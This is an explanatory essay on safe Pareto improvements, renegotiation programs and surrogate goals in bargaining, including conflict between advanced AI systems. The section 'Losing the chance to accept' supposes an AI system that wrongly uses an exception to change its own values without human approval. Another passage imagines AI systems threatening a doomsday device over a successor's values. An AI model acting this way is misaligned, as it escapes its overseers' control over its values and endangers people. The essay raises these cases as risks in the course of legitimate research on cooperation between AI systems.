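| What the players can commit to | Games with an improvement | Games where both players can gain |
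|---|---|---|
| One outcome at least as good as every surviving outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| New instructions for delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| A token game with destroyed value | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments help in by far the most games, but in 71 percent of those games only one player can gain. If we count only games where both can gain, they are only slightly ahead of new instructions for delegates with payments. The figures also depend on which options the players rule out. If players also discard options that are always worse than some random mixture of the others, the share of games where token games with payments help rises from 46.3 to 51.6 percent.

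Random games are probably a poor guide to bargaining. Their payoffs almost never tie, so one outcome has the largest total, and this makes it easier for payments to help someone. When two agents who value money at face value divide a fixed sum, every efficient agreement has the same total, so payments fail for the same reason as in symmetric Chicken. Delegates with new instructions could still make a clash harmless. The table's low figure for delegates may also understate their usefulness, because the search covered only outcomes from the original game, and a random game seldom contains a harmless copy of its own conflict.

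## Will each bargainer accept such an improvement, or does the problem return?

Two bargainers may both want conflict to be less harmful but disagree about what should replace it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, neither bargainer will end up worse off from this disagreement than if it had given in completely. Their result limits the damage from the disagreement but doesn't determine who gets more, and one of its assumptions looks doubtful for the programs they used.

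### Several possible improvements

When the agents in the scheduling game clash, they could fall back on slot 1 or slot 2 instead of slot 3. Either would be better for both than not meeting, but the first agent prefers slot 1 as the fallback and the second prefers slot 2. If each accepts only its favourite, they still don't meet. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

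Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how serious this problem is in their 350,000 random games. They treated the choice of an improvement as a bargaining problem in which disagreement means playing the original game, and they valued each improvement at the average gain it would bring if all the surviving outcomes were equally likely. The first column of figures in the table shows how often the players prefer different improvements in games where both can gain. The other two columns show, for those disputed games only, the average fraction of its largest possible gain that a player would get.

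| What the players can commit to | Players prefer different improvements | Gain under the other player's favourite | Gain under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome at least as good as every surviving outcome | 35% | 14% | 67% |
| The same, with payments | 53% | 10% | 55% |
| New instructions for delegates | 3% | 46% | 82% |
| The same, with payments | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| A token game | 39% | 15% | 68% |
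| A token game with destroyed value | 39% | 14% | 68% |
| A token game with payments | 63% | 9% | 62% |

Payments make disputes more common and put more at stake, because players can use them to shift gains from one to the other. Players have the most to argue about in token games with payments. When delegates get new instructions and there are no payments, the players nearly always want the same improvement, probably because there are few to choose from.

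These figures are for players who each know what every improvement is worth to the other. That value depends on how the other player expects the original game to turn out, which they may want to hide, so real disputes would probably be harder to settle. The Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules gave similar averages to the Nash solution, but these are taken over both players, so they don't show whether changing the rule shifts gains from one to the other.

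An agent may also reject every improvement because it fears that accepting one would lead its opponent to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, describes two versions of this fear in its 2026 research agenda. An opponent that accepts the improvement may demand more because it has less to lose from conflict. An opponent that rejects the improvement may also demand more once it knows that the agent was willing to accept.

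### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues study these fears in a program game, where each agent submits a program that can read the other's. An agent can turn any program into a renegotiation program by adding a rule that names a replacement for each outcome. The original program is then called the default. A replacement must be at least as good for both agents as the outcome it replaces, so the rule can't change anyone's payoff when the outcome is already efficient. The renegotiation program follows these steps:

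1. Read the other program. If it isn't a renegotiation program, run the default against it and take the action that the default chooses.
2. If it is one, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Look up the replacement that each program's rule names for that outcome.
4. If both rules name the same replacement, play your part in it.
5. Otherwise, play your part in the default outcome.

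Suppose both defaults in the scheduling game always name their own agent's favourite slot. If both rules replace this clash with slot 3, the agents meet there and get 1 each. If one rule names slot 3 and the other names slot 2, the clash remains. A default that would have given way without the fallback still does, because the defaults play against each other as if there were no fallback.

The improved outcome can still be a conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share of influence, while the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, the systems make the same demands, but an ordinary struggle for control replaces the doomsday device.

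Whether an agent should use such a program depends on how others react to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume the agents are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. That is, if two programs don't end up renegotiating, each responds to a renegotiation program as it would to that program's default. This seems plausible because a renegotiation program treats anyone who doesn't renegotiate as its default would.

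Given this assumption, an agent never loses by adding a replacement rule to its program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or specifies a different replacement, the outcome is the same as before. If it specifies the same replacement, the outcome is at least as good for both. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an agent will choose to renegotiate when it expects neither to gain nor to lose. This assumption is mild, because the agent gains on average if it sees any chance that the two rules will replace a clash with the same better outcome.

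The argument also helps with a gap that Oesterheld pointed out in the theory of safe improvements. In the Demand Game, the new instructions are better for both countries than letting their commissions play the original game. But Aliceland might compare the new instructions with a third option, such as ordering its commission always to demand the desert. A renegotiation program can have any program as its default, including one that always demands the desert, so an agent doesn't have to accept someone else's assumption about how it would otherwise have played.

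The argument works equally well for every replacement rule, however, so it gives the agents no reason to choose the same one. If one agent's rule replaces a clash with slot 1 and the other's replaces it with slot 2, they still don't meet, even though both have done what the argument recommends.

### A floor for both agents

To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both agents. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

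The agents need to use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing one doesn't create another bargaining problem, because an agent that dislikes a rule can compensate by changing its set. For example, if the rule favours the first agent, the second can leave the first agent's favourite outcomes out of its set. Any outcome the agents could reach under one rule is also available under another, so neither has a reason to insist on a particular rule.

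Their main result concerns the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each agent the least it would receive in any efficient outcome. If the agents in the scheduling game can use lotteries, the efficient outcomes run from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as slot 3.

Suppose the agents would otherwise clash and get nothing. The first agent adds to its set every outcome that gives the second exactly 1 and itself at least 1. On a graph of the two payoffs, these outcomes form a line from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The second agent adds the line from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two lines meet at (1, 1), so each agent gets 1 without having to guess which replacement the other would name. The first agent gives up nothing by doing this, because every outcome it added gives the second agent only what the second agent would have got by accepting slot 1.

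The outcomes an agent adds must depend on the other agent's program. Suppose the two sets already overlap at one outcome, an 80 percent chance of slot 1 and a 20 percent chance of no meeting, which is worth 2.4 to the first agent and 0.8 to the second. If the first agent added (1, 1), the selection rule might pick it, and the first agent would lose 1.4. The first agent should instead add the line from (2.4, 1) to (3, 1), where neither agent does worse than before. In general, an agent adds outcomes that give the other agent its minimum, or its previous payoff if that was higher. These outcomes must also give the agent adding them at least its own minimum and at least as much as before.

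The theorem applies whenever each agent's program is the best choice given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. If some agent would end up below its minimum, then all the agents can make these additions, each program is still a best choice given the same beliefs, and everyone gets at least their minimum. The proof requires two further assumptions:

- Each agent is certain that the others won't respond to its additions by accepting less. They may only accept some of the added outcomes as well.
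- If someone adds outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the selection rule would have picked, the rule's new choice is also at least as good for everyone.

The first agent never loses by making the additions, whatever the second accepts. If the second accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts some and the two would otherwise have clashed, the selection rule picks one of those, which is at least as good for both agents as the clash. If they would otherwise have agreed on another replacement, the added outcomes are at least as good for both as that replacement, so by the second assumption the new result is too. The second agent can reason in the same way, and once both have made the additions, their lines cross at an outcome that gives each at least its minimum. The proof also covers games with more than two agents.

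### Why the guarantee stops there

Both agents would prefer a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth (2, 2), to slot 3. But an agent that is optimistic about its opponent may not want to include the coin toss among the outcomes it accepts. Suppose the first agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the second will accept any improvement on a clash, and a 10 percent chance that it will accept only the line from (1, 1) to (1, 3). If the first agent accepts only its own line, it gets 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, or 2.8 on average. If it also accepts the coin toss, the selection rule may pick the toss in the first case, which would lower the average to 1.9.

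The first agent could accept the coin toss only from programs that refuse slot 1, but then the second agent would have a reason to refuse slot 1. This is why the assumption about punishment becomes implausible for more generous additions. If the second agent is just as optimistic, both keep to their own lines and get 1 each.

Further rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee more, even if the agents must make some progress in each. Suppose each agent expects the other to offer a little more every round, and almost everything in the last one. Each then does best by making very small concessions while it waits, and if both do this, they finish barely above the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, however many rounds there are and however small the margin, some beliefs that satisfy the paper's assumptions leave the agents within that margin of the floor. This doesn't mean that agents will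 usually do so badly. Two agents that each expected the other to insist on at least an equal chance of its favourite slot could both accept the coin toss.

### What the floor is worth

In the scheduling game, the floor gives each agent 1, half of what a coin toss would give them, instead of nothing. In the division example, the floor makes no difference. Giving all 100 dollars to one agent is efficient, so each agent's worst efficient outcome gives them nothing, the same as disagreement.

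Now suppose a failed negotiation over the 100 dollars lowers each agent's payoff by 20 units, perhaps because it leads to a fight. The floor is still (0, 0), but disagreement would give (−20, −20), so the guarantee removes the whole loss from the fight. The agents may still fail to share any of the money, and the theorem does not specify how they should share it.

The floor doesn't always prevent a fight that both sides would rather avoid. In the earlier example of two states disputing a territory worth 100, war was worth 48 to the first state and 32 to the second. Giving either state the whole territory is efficient, so the floor is again (0, 0). Both states get more than that by fighting, so the theorem doesn't guarantee them anything better than war.

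Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, present the result as a way to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. That is accurate if "catastrophic" means worse for both sides than surrender. A nuclear war would probably qualify, but many strikes, lawsuits and border wars would not, because at least one side expects to do better by fighting than by conceding everything.

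### Earlier uses of the floor

Matthew Rabin introduced the Pareto meet minimum in the early 1990s, in work on players who talk before they choose their actions. As DiGiovanni and colleagues describe his results, players in a bargaining problem get at least this minimum if they know each other's strategies, apart from any deliberate randomising. If their expectations about each other can be wrong, they may get less. Vasco Santos found similar results in 2000 for players who take turns making announcements. DiGiovanni and colleagues also allow wrong expectations, but their agents can submit programs that respond to each other. Together with the assumptions about punishment, this restores the guarantee.

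Armstrong's proposal, under which each agent gets the share the other considers fair for it, can lead to the same point. If each agent in the scheduling game thinks its own favourite slot is fair, each gets 1. The theorem gives an agent a reason to take part in such an arrangement even if it doesn't care about fairness.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposed a bargaining solution in 2022 that takes the Pareto meet minimum as its disagreement point. Starting there can make threats less useful. In the earlier example with 10 units to share, the first agent's threat changed the Nash solution from 5 each to 7 and 3. If no agreement can leave either agent with less than nothing, the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0) with or without the threat, so the Nash solution from that point is 5 each either way. But an agent with a strong threat would have reason to reject this starting point, so the agents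 would still have to agree on which solution to use.

### When the fallback invites harder demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and his co-authors did their work, now says that the programs in the theorem need revising. Suppose that after a clash the second agent would accept slot 1, because it would otherwise get nothing. The first agent's program then adds (1, 1) as a fallback for any program that is willing to renegotiate. The second agent can now refuse slot 1 and still get 1, the same as slot 1 would have given it, but the first agent gets 1 instead of 3. An agent that foresees this can't be certain that nobody will punish its additions.

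The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder because of it. If the second agent refused slot 1 in response to the offer, it would lose the fallback and get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this should work but hasn't confirmed it formally. The theorem is mathematically sound, but until someone confirms the repair, one of the theorem's assumptions is hard to defend for the programs it describes.

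Even with this repair, an agent has to expect others to respond to the details of its program. An opponent might use only a crude test, such as whether the agent accepts improvements at all, and demand more from agents that do. The opponent could have the same reason for avoiding the details that Bob had for not looking at Alice's program.

The repair also makes verification more demanding, because the first agent has to know both what the second's program does and what it would have done without the fallback. In a program game, it can find out by running the program on a different input, but a government can't test another government's cabinet this way. Surrogate goals might need less checking, because others would only have to verify that an AI system has the new goal and makes all the decisions itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this as an open question.

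### Who commits first

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the agents submit their programs simultaneously, so no agent can influence another's choice. If the first agent in the scheduling game could publish an irrevocable program that always names slot 1 and never renegotiates, the second would do best to name slot 1 too, and the first would have no use for a fallback. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous choice, but this needs more careful checking.

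Order also matters within one agent's decisions. An owner who fixes an AI system's demands before giving it a surrogate goal may choose reckless demands, because threats against that goal won't hurt the owner. If the system instead adopts the goal before choosing its demands, it has something to lose from those threats. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if the agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

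### Does safety raise demands?

A fallback is safe in that it leaves nobody worse off once the agents have chosen their default programs. But agents who expect a fallback may choose different defaults. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 dollars, both value money at face value, and a clash costs each of them 20 dollars. The first agent thinks the second will accept a demand for 50 dollars with probability 0.95 and a demand for 60 dollars with probability 0.8. The table shows the first agent's average payoff.

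| First agent's demand | A clash costs 20 | A clash costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| 60 dollars | 44 | 48 |

Without a fallback, the first agent asks for 50 dollars. If it expects a fallback to (0, 0), it asks for 60. If its estimates are right, clashes become four times as common, and the second agent's average payoff falls from 46.5 to 32. Their combined average falls from 93 to 80, so both could have been better off with a suitable division and no fallback.

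The second agent might therefore accept an improvement only if this doesn't raise the first agent's demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two working definitions of this condition:

- Participation independence: the agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

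In the example, the first agent satisfies participation independence if it demands 60 dollars whatever the second agent does. The second then has no reason to stay out, since if it did, it would face the same demand and might also lose 20 in a clash. But the first agent violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have asked for only 50 if it had known there would be no fallback.

Participation independence holds automatically in the basic model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, because the agents choose their programs at the same time and the defaults ignore whether the other side renegotiates. The model does not ensure foreknowledge independence. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that the precise argument for requiring it is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. The example gives one reason to want it. If the first agent demands more because it expects a fallback,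 and the second agent does not renegotiate after all, the higher demand makes a real fight more likely and neither agent is protected.

### Losing the chance to accept

An agent can also lose the ability to accept an improvement before it has worked out whether it should. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by allowing the system to adopt surrogate goals when it can't consult a human. But this exception needs care, because a system that wrongly concluded nobody was available could use it to change its values without permission.

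The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without special encouragement. It worries mainly that these systems, or the people directing them, will make hasty commitments first. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether giving them material about safe improvements changes their advice.
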